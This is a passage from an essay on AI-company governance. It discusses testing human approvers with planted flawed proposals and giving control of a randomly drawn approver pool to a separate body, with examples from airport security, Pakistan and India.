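Carelessness is easier to prove than a bad motive, because an organisation can test for it. Pistillo and colleagues and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* both suggest mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and counting how many each approver catches. American airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons into their live X-ray feeds.

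Such a test can separate good approvers from bad ones fairly well. Suppose a careful approver catches 90% of planted flaws, a careless one catches 50%, and the company removes anyone who misses at least four out of ten. This rule would remove about 83% of the careless approvers and about 1% of the careful ones. A removal that followed the rule would be hard to misrepresent, and an approver who had refused an executive's request could cite their score.

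Testing approvers with planted, flawed proposals has weaknesses. An approver who refuses everything would get a perfect score, so the company also has to count how often approvers turn down sound proposals. Whoever writes the flawed proposals could give easy ones to friends and hard ones to critics, which is a reason to assign them at random. Approvers who suspect a test may pay more attention than usual. If each approver decides only two real requests a year, ten planted ones would take up most of their time.

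If the company trusted these scores enough, it could also use them to give the best performers first choice of weeks, much as Pakistan's tax department used revenue figures. That would reward good approvers, but it would also make the rota easier for requesters to predict.

### A separate body to control the pool

A company could also divide the scheduler's power. One body would choose the pool of approvers, each request would go to an approver drawn at random from that pool, and the executives who want approvals would control neither step. An executive who wanted a doubtful request to pass would then need help from a body with no stake in the request, and that body could improve the odds but not guarantee approval.

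The draw and the separate body are each much more effective when the other is in place. Without the draw, an executive could still pick the most lenient approver from an honestly chosen pool. If there were a draw but no separate body, the executive could gradually fill the pool with lenient people, so that the draw would tend to select one.

The arrangement has drawbacks even if everyone behaves well. Executives responsible for a product would have to accept decisions by people they did not choose, and they could reasonably complain if those people knew too little about the product. Filling a vacancy would take longer. In a small company, or in a narrow speciality such as the biological risks of AI, there may not be 12 qualified people to choose from.

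As with Delhi's officials and India's Election Commission, whoever appoints the separate body could influence the pool through it, even if its members had secure terms. This would be harder if several parties, such as the board, a regulator and the approvers themselves, appointed members. But sharing appointments would also give influence to parties that might use it for their own purposes, such as a regulator that wanted to block a company's products for political reasons.
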